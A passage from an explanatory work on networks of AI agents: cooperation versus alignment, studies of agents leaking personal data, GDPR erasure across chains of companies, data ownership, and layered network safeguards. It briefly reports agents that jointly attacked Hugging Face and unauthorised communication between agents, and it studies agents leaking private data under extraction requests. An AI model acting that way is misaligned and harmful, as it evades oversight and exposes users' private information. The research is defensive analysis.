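Trivedi and colleagues go further, arguing that it is unhelpful to treat specifying the right objective as the central problem, because an individual system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in something harmful. They propose aiming for cooperation instead.

Their argument starts from how developers train AI, which usually assumes that the world responds to an agent's actions according to fixed rules. That is, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s doesn't depend on the agent's policy, its overall way of behaving. This assumption fails once the agent works among people and other agents that adapt to it. Suppose a booking agent learns that a popular restaurant releases its unsold tables at five o'clock, and takes them all within seconds. The restaurant will probably change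 its system, making what the agent learned useless. Trivedi and colleagues call such behaviour self-undermining, because the more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason it gives others to change it.

They think that greater capability could make this worse, since stronger agents provoke stronger reactions. The outcome depends on which stable arrangement, or equilibrium, the participants settle into, and some equilibria are much better than others. They use "cooperation" to mean how a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. This can include competition between individuals, so their proposal doesn't favour price-fixing.

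The definition still requires somebody to decide which equilibria are beneficial, and for whom. This is much the same question that alignment poses for a single system, applied to a whole society. Cooperation in this sense can't fully replace alignment, because it needs a standard of what people want.

The members' own alignment still matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well in the everyday sense, sharing discoveries, dividing the work and sometimes respecting each other's vetoes. Teaching them to cooperate better without changing their aims could have made the attack worse. Trivedi and colleagues could fairly reply that by cooperation they mean a property of the whole arrangement, including the people affected, and not a skill to train into agents. But developers who adopt cooperation as a goal may well train it as a skill, and OpenAI's explanation of how the unauthorised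 communication began suggests that this carries risks.

Trivedi and colleagues are right in the case of the prisoner's dilemma. Making either agent more loyal or intelligent would not help the two shops, but changing the rules would. If both owners agreed to a penalty of more than 2 for a large advertising budget, the same two agents would choose small budgets and each shop would earn 3. If the penalty were instead for charging a low price, each shop would also earn 3, but their customers would pay higher prices.

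## How personal data spread and combine in a network

Agents have to share information to cooperate, and in everyday tasks much of that information is about people. A single assistant doing a whole task can keep what its user tells it in one place, but when specialists divide the task, each needs some of that information to do its part.

Suppose an orchestrator passes a user's request to three specialist agents, each of which calls one outside tool and keeps one log. Personal details in the request can then end up in three messages, three tool calls and three logs, as well as in any memory the agents share. Each copy may have a different owner, retention period and set of readers, and deleting the original conversation does not delete the copies.

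An orchestrator could send each specialist only the data it needs, but it often can't tell in advance which data that will be. Forwarding the whole request is more likely to get the work done, but it creates many unnecessary copies of the data.

### A medical appointment

Suppose a patient asks her AI assistant to arrange a follow-up visit to a gynaecology clinic. She gives it her test result and insurance details, and mentions that she won't be able to drive home afterwards and that her employer doesn't know about any of this. The assistant acts as orchestrator and delegates tasks to a calendar agent, an insurance agent and a travel agent.

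Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information, and not only on how secret it is. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. Judging a flow therefore requires knowing who sends what to whom, about whom, and on what condition.

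| Recipient | What the job requires | What would break the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | Date, time, length and place | The test result, or an entry that colleagues can read |
| Insurance agent | Name, birth date, policy number, and the diagnosis if the insurer has to approve the visit | Notes from unrelated consultations |
| Travel agent | Pick-up point, destination and time | The test result or the diagnosis |

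The diagnosis may go to the insurance agent but not to the travel agent, so a rule that only labels it "sensitive" would get one of the two flows wrong. The insurer receives the diagnosis on the condition that it is used to decide whether to pay for the visit. Using it later to price her life insurance would break the norm, even if no one else received it.

Some flows of personal data are improper only because of what happens later. Three months after the visit, the same travel agent might book her a business trip through her employer's system. If the agent finds her treatment in the shared memory and mentions it to explain why she needs a flexible ticket, her employer learns about the treatment, which she wanted to keep private.

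The theory is less helpful where no norms exist yet. The clinic's address reveals the kind of appointment to the travel agent, even if the orchestrator sends only the minimum. Patients have long given such addresses to taxi drivers, but drivers don't usually keep a searchable record of them. It isn't clear whether the norm for taxi drivers also covers the travel agent.

### What agents send each other

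A similar case has occurred in practice. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports an audit of real healthcare workflows in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a second agent, which handled verification, contained the patient's complete medical record. Anyone who checked only the confirmation would have missed this disclosure.

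One benchmark measured how often AI agents leak sensitive facts, using 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical task came with 29 sensitive facts about an invented person or business, and experts in the field decided which three the agents needed. Five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. Any unneeded fact that appeared in an output, a message or the shared memory counted as a leak.

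The single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs and the pairs in 27.2%. But the pairs also leaked through their messages to each other in 68.8% of runs and through shared memory in 46.7%. Counting everywhere the researchers looked, 68.9% of the pairs' runs leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that checking only final outputs misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs that leaked internally and had a clean output. They understate their result, because checking only final outputs misses about 61% of the runs that leaked.

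Leaks in messages were most common in healthcare tasks, occurring in 87.1% of runs. Leak rates also varied widely between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

Deliberate attacks explain very little of this. Half of the tasks involved no attack, and messages in those runs leaked 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than in the runs with the strongest attacks. The cause seems to be ordinary delegation, in which the coordinator passes on the whole context of a task. A smaller attack-free test of four frameworks for building agent teams found message leaks in 28% to 35% of cases. The attack-free runs in the main experiment rule out attacks as the reason for this gap, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them. The leak rate evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

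A leak in this sense does not necessarily harm anyone. If one company runs both agents and secures its records, an unnecessary fact in a message may never reach an outsider, although sending it may still breach a legal duty to limit the use of data. Leaks to external tools are more serious. In a separate test of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

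Agents might also be less careful because the recipient is a machine. The same three researchers tested this in a later study, *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). They gave four models identical data and privacy rules and changed only the description of the recipient. In plain text, the models disclosed protected data 83.3% of the time to a person and 94.8% of the time to an AI agent. These rates are high because the requests asked for the data directly or tried to extract them. In a test without such pressure, data leaked in 12% of cases.

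When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the difference almost disappeared, with rates of 82.6% for people and 83.1% for agents. Since much of the traffic between agents is structured, the effect may matter less in real networks than the plain-text result suggests.

GPT-4o may disclose more to agents because the setting is technical, rather than because the recipient is a machine. In a further test, it disclosed an average of 4.2 facts to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the last two figures are too close to distinguish. A similar test on Llama 3.3 70B found no reliable effect, even though that model had shown the largest difference in the main experiment.

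### Who else receives the data

AgentLeak's networks had only two agents. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of AgentLeak's tasks with up to ten agents, connected in different ways. Adding agents changed who received the leaked data but hardly changed how often something leaked, which was between 60.6% and 62.8% of tasks in every arrangement.

Without any attacks, protected data reached at least one of the added agents, none of which had permission to receive it, in 35.3% of tasks when a single coordinator directed six workers. The figure was about 45% when all the agents could communicate with each other, whether there were four, seven or ten of them, and 49.9% in a hierarchy with two managers under a head. More parties can therefore learn about the patient's appointment even if her assistant is no more careless than before.

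How far personal data spread also depends on how the network stores information. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared two frameworks using the same hierarchy and the same model. In AutoGen, agents pass messages, so data travel further only if each agent repeats them. Data leaked to added agents in 34.0% of runs when the added agent was in direct contact with the agent that first had the data, and in 2.8% when the data had to go through an intermediary. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that later agents can read, the corresponding rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. The unreliable hand-offs that make long chains of agents fail can therefore protect privacy by accident, and a shared record removes that protection.

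When eight frameworks ran the same tasks on the same model, leak rates ranged from 43.4% for AutoGen to 0.3% for Google's Agent Development Kit. Within a single framework, LangGraph, data reached added agents in 57% to 66% of tasks with GPT-5 mini but in only 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as account numbers, but it passed on a person's criminal history in 63.6% of the cases that involved one.

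These rates vary too much to predict the rate for any particular product. The people in all the tests are invented, most of the settings are simulated, and AgentLeak's five models date from 2024 and newer versions now exist. Automated judges did most of the counting, though a human expert agreed with AgentLeak's detection system on 94 of 100 sampled leaks. Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers because both sides of each comparison use the same tasks and judge.

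### Memory and imitation

A network that stores information about its users has more to disclose. Sharma and colleagues gave pairs of agents the memories of invented people, averaging 147 personal facts per person, and ran 4,410 conversations between the agents, such as one between a tenant and a landlord. GPT-5 had labelled which facts were appropriate to share in each task.

Models that shared more of the facts a task required also tended to share more of those it didn't. None of the seven models tested was both thorough and discreet. This is a problem for specialised systems, which need enough context to be useful. It may be partly due to the models' limited ability, since all seven were fairly small open models and a better model should be able to tell the two kinds of fact apart.

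Longer conversations can leak more personal data. Going from one exchange to six roughly tripled leakage in one small reasoning model, raised it by 40% in a Llama model, and made no difference in a third model. Sharma and colleagues give the first model's leak rate after six exchanges as about 5% in one place and 49.5% in another, so only the relative changes are usable.

Most of the leakage came in the first one or two exchanges. Ogundoyin and Ikram found the same in conversations of up to 20 turns. They also found that when one agent asked another to confirm something, the reply disclosed the protected fact 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. The models may have learned this habit from office communication, where repeating a value to confirm it is good practice.

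Agents may also copy each other's disclosures of private information. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a social network like Moltbook with 2,533 agents, each with a profile of about 97 facts about its imaginary owner. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies. A reply disclosed private information 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had done so, and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't.

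Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion, but the topic of a discussion could produce the same pattern. More than 16% of contributions in the introductions community leaked personal details, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Two consecutive replies in an introductions thread may both contain personal details because that is what the thread is for. A fairer test would compare replies within the same thread.

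Even if imitation explains the whole difference, it added little to the total. If a share p of replies leaks, then

p = 0.016(1 − p) + 0.128p

which gives p ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%, the overall rate that Priyanshu and colleagues observed. Without any imitation, the rate would have been 1.6%. Imitation would matter much more in a network where leaks were already common, because more replies would then follow a leak.

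### How harmless facts identify a person

A network can reveal a sensitive fact even if no agent in it disclosed that fact, when somebody combines pieces of information that look harmless on their own.

Identifying a person is the simplest case. If a fact is true of n people out of N, it provides

log₂(N/n)

bits of information, and each bit halves the number of people it could be. Singling out one person among 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits. Living in a particular district of 10,000 people provides about 20. A full date of birth provides about 15, because there are some 30,000 possible dates for people now alive. Sex provides one more. If the three facts are independent, they add up to 36 bits, which is more than enough on average.

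Counting gives the same result. There are about 60,000 combinations of birth date and sex, and only 10,000 residents. If the combinations are equally common, a given resident has about an 85% chance of being the only one with hers. Real facts overlap, so they identify people somewhat less well than this. In a district full of student housing, for example, many residents were born within a few years of each other.

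Suppose all three agents remove the patient's name before they store a log. The travel agent's log still has the district where the car picked her up, the insurance agent's has her date of birth, and the calendar agent's mentions a gynaecology clinic, which almost always indicates her sex. None of these details identifies her on its own, so each agent could truthfully report that it had stored nothing that identifies a patient. But if the logs share a task number, anyone who obtains all three and a register of local residents can probably work out who visited the clinic.

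Facts can also combine to reveal something new about a person whose name is already known. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, describe three agents that separately hold a shop's customer names, its purchase records and a set of insurance claims. Someone who questioned each agent in turn could learn that a customer named John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. He is probably worried about his heart, though he could have bought them for someone else.

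Patil and colleagues tested 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless versions. When the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, those running on Qwen3-32B stopped the questioner from learning the sensitive fact in 31.1% of cases, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1%. The questioner learned at least part of it in the remaining 68.9% and 65.9%. The same agents let harmless tasks succeed at exactly these rates, so on average they did not distinguish between sensitive and harmless cases. GPT-5 did better, blocking 70.5% of the sensitive cases.

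These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers built each scenario so that the facts would fit together and gave the questioner a correct plan for combining them. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same kind of inference in ordinary office tasks and found none. They checked 179,098 times whether a protected fact could be worked out from material that didn't state it, including material pooled from two agents. An automated judge flagged 550 possible cases, but a manual review rejected them all.

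The two findings are compatible. Many of the protected facts in the office tasks, such as account numbers, can't be deduced from other information the way a health worry can. Combined inference is therefore a danger mainly when someone is looking for a particular fact and has some idea where the pieces are. In everyday use, direct disclosure followed by forwarding is probably the greater problem.

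### What reduces leaks, and what it costs

The simplest measure is to tell the agents to protect private information. In AgentLeak's tests of defences, a privacy instruction cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. In the simulated social network, a similar instruction reduced the number of leaking contributions by 79% for GPT-5 but by only 20% for GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues found that instructions helped one small model considerably and another hardly at all. Instructions are worth using, but it isn't safe to rely on them without testing the particular model and channel.

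Filters on the final output prevent leaks only in that output. One filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but had no effect on leaks in messages or memory, which it didn't inspect.

El Yagoubi and colleagues therefore built a filter for the internal channels, which masked any sensitive fact that the task didn't require. In 120 tasks, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data it had removed. Stricter settings, which let agents share no sensitive data at all, reduced completion much further, to between 35% and 65% in 50 tasks chosen to test the trade-off between privacy and completion. In the appointment example, such a setting would keep the diagnosis from the insurance agent, and the insurer might then refuse to approve the visit.

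What Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter removes depends on the recipient, as contextual integrity requires. The filter looks for protected facts in each message before it is sent, and disguises or removes those the recipient may not have. This reduced unauthorised disclosures from 96.7% to about 29%. Removing every protected fact from every message reduced them to 28.3%, but allowed only 20.5% of the disclosures that recipients were entitled to, while the recipient-aware filter allowed 94.1%.

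Nearly all the disclosures that got past the recipient-aware filter did so because the filter failed to recognise a protected fact. This is hard to fix because agents often paraphrase. In AgentLeak, 82% of detected leaks were restatements such as "being treated for diabetes", which software that searches for codes and numbers would miss.

Both message filters also relied on the benchmark's list of which facts each task or recipient required, and a real network might not have such a list. A hospital could write one for its own agents, but in an open market it isn't clear who would write it or make everyone follow it. Cryptographic and statistical methods can hide some values altogether, but an agent that needs to read a diagnosis has to receive it in some form.

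None of these filters addresses combined inference, because each message may be harmless on its own. Patil and colleagues tried two defences against it. In the first, they told each agent to consider what the questioner might already know and could infer from the next answer. In the second, they let the agents see each other's records of questions and answers and vote on each request, and a single objection was enough to block it. In the table, the first number is the percentage of sensitive cases blocked and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks completed.

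| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1, 68.9 | 34.1, 65.9 | 70.5, 63.6 |
| Considering what the questioner could infer | 88.8, 57.1 | 96.6, 52.9 | 94.2, 61.6 |
| Sharing records and voting | 86.5, 70.2 | 89.9, 69.7 | 88.0, 66.3 |

Voting blocked most of the sensitive cases without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. But in matched pairs, the agents both blocked the sensitive version and completed the harmless one at most 61.8% of the time. GPT-5 did about as well without voting when each agent had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions, so stronger models may not need to consult each other.

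That would be an advantage, because the vote itself reduces privacy in a way the table doesn't show. To notice that somebody is collecting pieces of information about John's medical situation, the agents have to show each other which pieces they have already given away, so every voting agent ends up with all of those pieces.

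## Legal rights over data that many systems handle

Filters and careful design can reduce leaks, but once a person's data have spread, she has to rely on her legal rights against the companies that hold them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives her an unusually broad set of rights. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and it can bind companies outside the EU that serve or monitor people in the EU. But to use most of these rights, she first needs to know which company to ask.

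### Who has to answer

The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and two companies that decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Only people, companies, public authorities and similar bodies can have these roles, so the company that runs an AI agent is responsible, not the agent.

Suppose the patient who booked a gynaecology appointment used an assistant from Company A, which passed the details of her journey to a travel agent run by Company B. If B only books the car as instructed, it is A's processor. B then needs a contract with A, may bring in another processor only with A's written authorisation, and must delete or return the data afterwards. If B also uses the details to decide which hotels to advertise to her, it becomes a controller for that use.

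If A and B were joint controllers, she could exercise her rights against either of them, whatever their contract said. But companies that trade in an open market usually have their own purposes, which makes them separate controllers. WiredGov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI* relays a warning from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the roles may be harder to tell apart when several companies supply parts of one system.

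### What a person can demand

Article 5 of the GDPR limits what every controller may do, whether or not anyone complains. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and forbids later uses incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows it to process only the data those purposes require. Both rules resemble contextual integrity. An orchestrator that forwards a patient's whole request to a travel agent probably breaks the minimisation rule, even if nobody reads the extra details.

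Other articles give people rights they can invoke themselves:

| Right | What a person can obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, with their purposes, source and recipients | The text allows "categories of recipient" in place of names |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully | Exceptions for legal duties, legal claims and free expression, among others |
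| Notice (Article 19) | The controller tells each recipient about an erasure or correction | No duty if this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
| Portability (Article 20) | Her data in a machine-readable format, for transfer to another company | Only data she provided, and only if the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Protection from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A contract, a law or her explicit consent can permit them |

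Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make these rights more useful against a network. In a case about the Austrian postal service, the court held that people can generally demand the actual names of the recipients of their data, unless the controller can't identify them. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Without that ruling, a network's operators might avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between agents. One operator could claim that its agent only supplied a score, and another that its agent only applied a threshold.

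The UK inherited the GDPR, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some restrictions on automated decisions, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*.

### One erasure request and five agents

Suppose the patient wants every record of her trip to the clinic deleted. Company A's assistant sent the clinic's address to B's travel agent, which passed it to C's car-dispatch agent. C shared its trip history with D, whose agent builds customer profiles. D supplied the profiles to E, whose agent used them to train a model that predicts demand for journeys. The trip is over, so A no longer needs the details and must erase them if she asks, unless an exception applies.

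If B and C acted only as processors, the law works well in theory. A can order B to delete the data, and B's contract with C must impose the same duty on C. D, however, is a controller because it uses the trips for its own purposes. Under Article 19, whoever disclosed the data as a controller must tell D about an erasure, but the notice itself doesn't require D to erase the data. D might claim its own legal grounds for keeping the data, and if it erases nothing, it has no erasure to report to E.

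The request may not reach D, because C's agent could have found D on a market and dealt with it only once. The GDPR requires controllers to keep records of their processing, but these need only list categories of recipients. If each of the four notices in the chain has a 90% chance of being sent, received and acted on, E learns of the request only about 66% of the time. The patient could instead ask each company in turn who received her data. Each has a month to answer, or three months if the request is complex, so five answers could take five months, or 15 if all the requests are complex.

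Copies in memory are another obstacle. Guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, distinguishes the working memory an agent uses for a task from the "management memory" it uses to learn over time. A&O Shearman's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (2026) reports that both kinds of memory may hold personal data. B's agent might have stored a note that this customer can't drive after her hospital visits. The note is still information about her, but a search for the clinic's name wouldn't find it.

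Suppose D also inferred from two trips that she is having fertility treatment. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data without explicit consent or another specific justification, and D probably has neither. She would then have a strong claim to erasure, whether or not the inference is correct. But she may never learn of the inference. D should have told her within a month of obtaining her data, unless that would have taken disproportionate effort. A notice from C would cover only the trip, so D could delete the trip and keep the inference.

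E has no single record to delete from its model, because training adjusted the model's numbers using many people's data at once. Retraining without her data is the most reliable remedy, but it can cost as much as the original training. A developer can prepare for this by splitting the data into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. One deletion then requires retraining only one part. If 100 requests arrive together from people spread randomly across the parts, they will affect nearly all 20, though the cost per request will be about a hundredth of a full retraining. Splitting the data can also make the predictions less accurate.

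Whether E's model contains her personal data depends on what someone could extract from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A language model trained on her messages might repeat them, while a model that predicts only that more people will travel on Tuesdays may reveal nothing about her.

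### EDPS v SRB

These rights apply only to personal data. Companies often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which is called pseudonymisation. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on whether such data are still personal for a recipient without the key.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the people affected complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled that decision.

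The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. It also held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But it found that the duty to inform people depends on whether the original controller could identify them when it collected the data, so the SRB had to inform them even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions.

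The second point matters a great deal when each member of a network holds only a fragment of the data. For example, the patient's travel, insurance and calendar logs identify her only in combination. If the travel company has no realistic way to obtain the other two logs, its own log may not be personal data in its hands, in which case she has no right to see the entry or have it deleted.

Under the GDPR's recitals, whether a way of identifying someone is realistic depends on cost, time and available technology. AI agents could reduce the cost and time, since a questioner can collect fragments of information by asking one agent after another. A merger or a new software connection could also turn an anonymous log into personal data without any change to the log.

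The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, would make this somewhat easier to judge. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* describes three tests: whether the data single out one individual's record, whether somebody could link that record to another data set, and whether the data support a specific and meaningful inference. If the answer to all three is no, the data may count as anonymous. Otherwise, they need further assessment. A task number shared by three logs is an obvious problem under the second test.

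The draft treats processors differently. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that a processor takes on the controller's perspective, so the data are personal for the processor if the controller can identify people. The article calls this reasoning hard to follow, because an independent company could hold identical data without the GDPR applying to them. The rule prevents a controller from avoiding its duties by outsourcing the work, but it also means the patient's rights over the travel log could depend on a contract she has never seen.

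The GDPR offers a partial remedy. A controller that can't tell whose data it holds doesn't have to find out, but a person can regain her rights by supplying information that identifies her record. This would be practical if an assistant gave its user a receipt with the task number and the name of everyone who received her data.

### What regulators have said about agents

No regulator has yet solved the five-agent problem. The ICO set out its early thinking in January 2026 and listed several risks that the erasure example illustrates, including unclear roles, unintended inferences about sensitive matters, and complexity that makes rights harder to exercise. It also warned that companies may define their purposes for using data too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks. It mentioned privacy management agents as one opportunity. Such an agent could send the patient's five requests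 for her and follow up on the answers, though it would need access to much of the same data.

Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the January report isn't formal guidance. In November, Malcolm (2026) wrote for the ICO, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, that a call for evidence had just closed and that guidance was due to follow in spring 2027. In the meantime, he advises people to give agents limited access at first and to check what the agents remember.

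Spain's guidance is more specific. According to A&O Shearman, controllers must document how data flow and identify each third party and its role. This would make recipients much easier to trace, but it would be hard to do for an agent that finds new suppliers by itself. The AEPD also recommends a "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The patient's assistant would break the rule if it read emails from strangers, held her medical details and booked cars without asking her. If three separate agents each did one of these things, all three would comply, so the rule protects her only if "system" means the whole network.

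Turkey's authority warns that linking data sources can reveal sensitive information indirectly and make anonymised data identifiable again, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026).

The EDPB doesn't appear to have issued guidelines specifically on AI agents. Besides the draft on anonymisation, the most relevant text is its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It calls for a case-by-case analysis of which companies are controllers or processors when several help build a training data set, and recommends filtering out unnecessary data before and after collection.

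Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read. They dropped the plans after the regulator intervened. It considers such training incompatible with the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote to an agent's user probably don't know that the agent exists. Intervening before training is far more practical than asking a company like E to remove data afterwards.

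### Proposed changes in the EU

The rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital law, including the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EU has already adopted the package's AI part. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed a negotiating position on the data protection part (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had their own position (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The current GDPR applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

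The Council would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says this article reflects EDPS v SRB, so the same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient. The privacy group noyb fears a much larger effect. It claims that user IDs, IP addresses and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a new article can narrow the definition in practice without changing its wording.

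A second proposal would affect D and E more directly. According to noyb, companies that use personal data for AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in doing so and wouldn't need consent. The patient would then have no consent to withdraw and would have to object instead, which again requires knowing whom to object to. Health data would still have extra protection, but the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council also supports an exception for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards.

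### California's approach

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it uses personal data. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) generally lets a business use such data until the consumer objects, and it covers only businesses that meet certain thresholds. Californians can ask a business what it knows about them, have it delete information it collected from them, and stop it from selling or sharing their data.

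California has a purpose limitation rule too. National Law Review's *The BR Privacy & Security Download* (2026) describes it as a limit on uses of personal data that consumers wouldn't reasonably expect. The state's attorney general cited the rule in early 2026 when he began investigating shops and hotels that may use such data to set individual prices.

California gives the patient weaker rights over D's inference than the GDPR does. She could ask to see the inference, but the CCPA's deletion right covers only information a business collected from her. California does better than the GDPR when she doesn't know who holds her data. Under a separate law, Californians can use one state website to send a deletion request to every registered data broker, so if D were registered, her request would reach it even if she didn't know its name. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August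 2026.

The CCPA also lets businesses pay consumers who agree to the collection or sale of their data. Some people think such payment should be the norm.

### Should people own their data or be paid for it?

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argued in 2018 for "data dignity", the idea that people who supply the data that makes AI useful should be paid for it and have a say in its use. Individuals have little bargaining power, so organisations similar to trade unions would negotiate for them. To pay contributors, companies would have to record whose data they used, and these records would also make it easier to erase a person's data.

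Payments might be disappointing, however. If an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue shared a tenth of it equally among a billion people, each would receive $5 a year. Supporters could reply that payments should depend on the value of each contribution, since a specialist's notes on a rare disease are worth far more than an ordinary message. But it is hard to measure how much one person's data improved a model that learned from millions of people.

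In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA does this with health data for medical research and does not pay members for taking part. The right to portability helps such cooperatives because it lets members bring in their data from companies, though not what those companies have inferred about them.

Decentralised networks rely more on markets. SingularityNET, which Ben Goertzel helped to found in 2017, lets developers sell AI services for cryptocurrency, and one service can buy from another. A related project, Ocean Protocol, sells access to data. Sellers can keep the data on their own computers and let buyers run a program on it there, so the buyer gets a result but no copy of the data. This is an improvement on the chain of five agents, although the result may still reveal something personal. Many of these networks also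 rely on permanent records, which make a right to erasure hard to honour.

One objection to letting people own and sell their data is that privacy shouldn't be traded. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, and a 2019 directive on digital services states that personal data can't be considered a commodity. In a market, poor people would have the strongest reason to sell, so privacy could become something that mainly the rich keep. Ownership also fits awkwardly with the GDPR, which lets people withdraw consent at any time. Unlike the seller of a car, someone who "sells" her data by consenting to its use can later stop any further use that depends on her consent. Supporters of data ownership can answer that companies already profit from the data without paying for it, so banning payment doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

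A stronger objection is that one person's data also reveal information about other people. Suppose Ana and Ben are close friends who each value their privacy at $10. A company that has Ana's messages can work out 80% of what it wants to know about Ben. The company pays Ana slightly more than $10 for her data. Ben then has only about $2 worth of privacy left, so he accepts slightly more than $2. Together they receive about $12 for privacy they valued at $20, although each made a sensible choice. If each had expected the other to sell, both might have accepted about $2 each.

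A cooperative could prevent this by negotiating for Ana and Ben together, so collective bargaining is better than individual sales. But it can't represent people who never joined. If Ana sells her genetic data, she also reveals a good deal about her sister, who may have refused every offer. The Irish regulator objects to training on private messages for the same reason, since one person's permission can't cover everybody who wrote to her. Protecting those people requires limits on what a buyer may do, whatever the seller has agreed to.

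## Safeguards for whole networks and their conflict with privacy

Legal limits on AI and data need somebody to enforce them, and a network of agents can cause harm much faster than a court can respond. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose safeguards for the places where agents trade with each other. They have a patchwork AGI in mind but think weaker networks need safeguards too. Their plan has four layers:

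| Layer | Purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | Gated sandboxes, verified identities, deposits, taxes, circuit breakers |
| Minimum standards for members | Keep out agents that are unsafe on their own | Alignment, resistance to attack, local containment, a reliable off switch |
| Monitoring | Find problems that the rules missed | Live risk tracking, human overseers, simulated attacks, a search for emerging general intelligence |
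| Regulation | Supply authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

The layers can be imperfect if they fail in different circumstances. If each misses 10% of dangerous events and the misses are independent, only 0.01% of those events get past all four. As with voting, however, shared weaknesses limit how low the miss rate can go. If 2% of dangerous events exploit a flaw in the AI model that all the automated checkers run on, the plan misses at least those 2%.

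Tomašev and colleagues say that failures of the safeguards must be largely uncorrelated, but the safeguards they propose depend heavily on one another. For example, deposits, reputations, insurance and liability all stop working if nobody can tell who owns an agent.

### A market with gates

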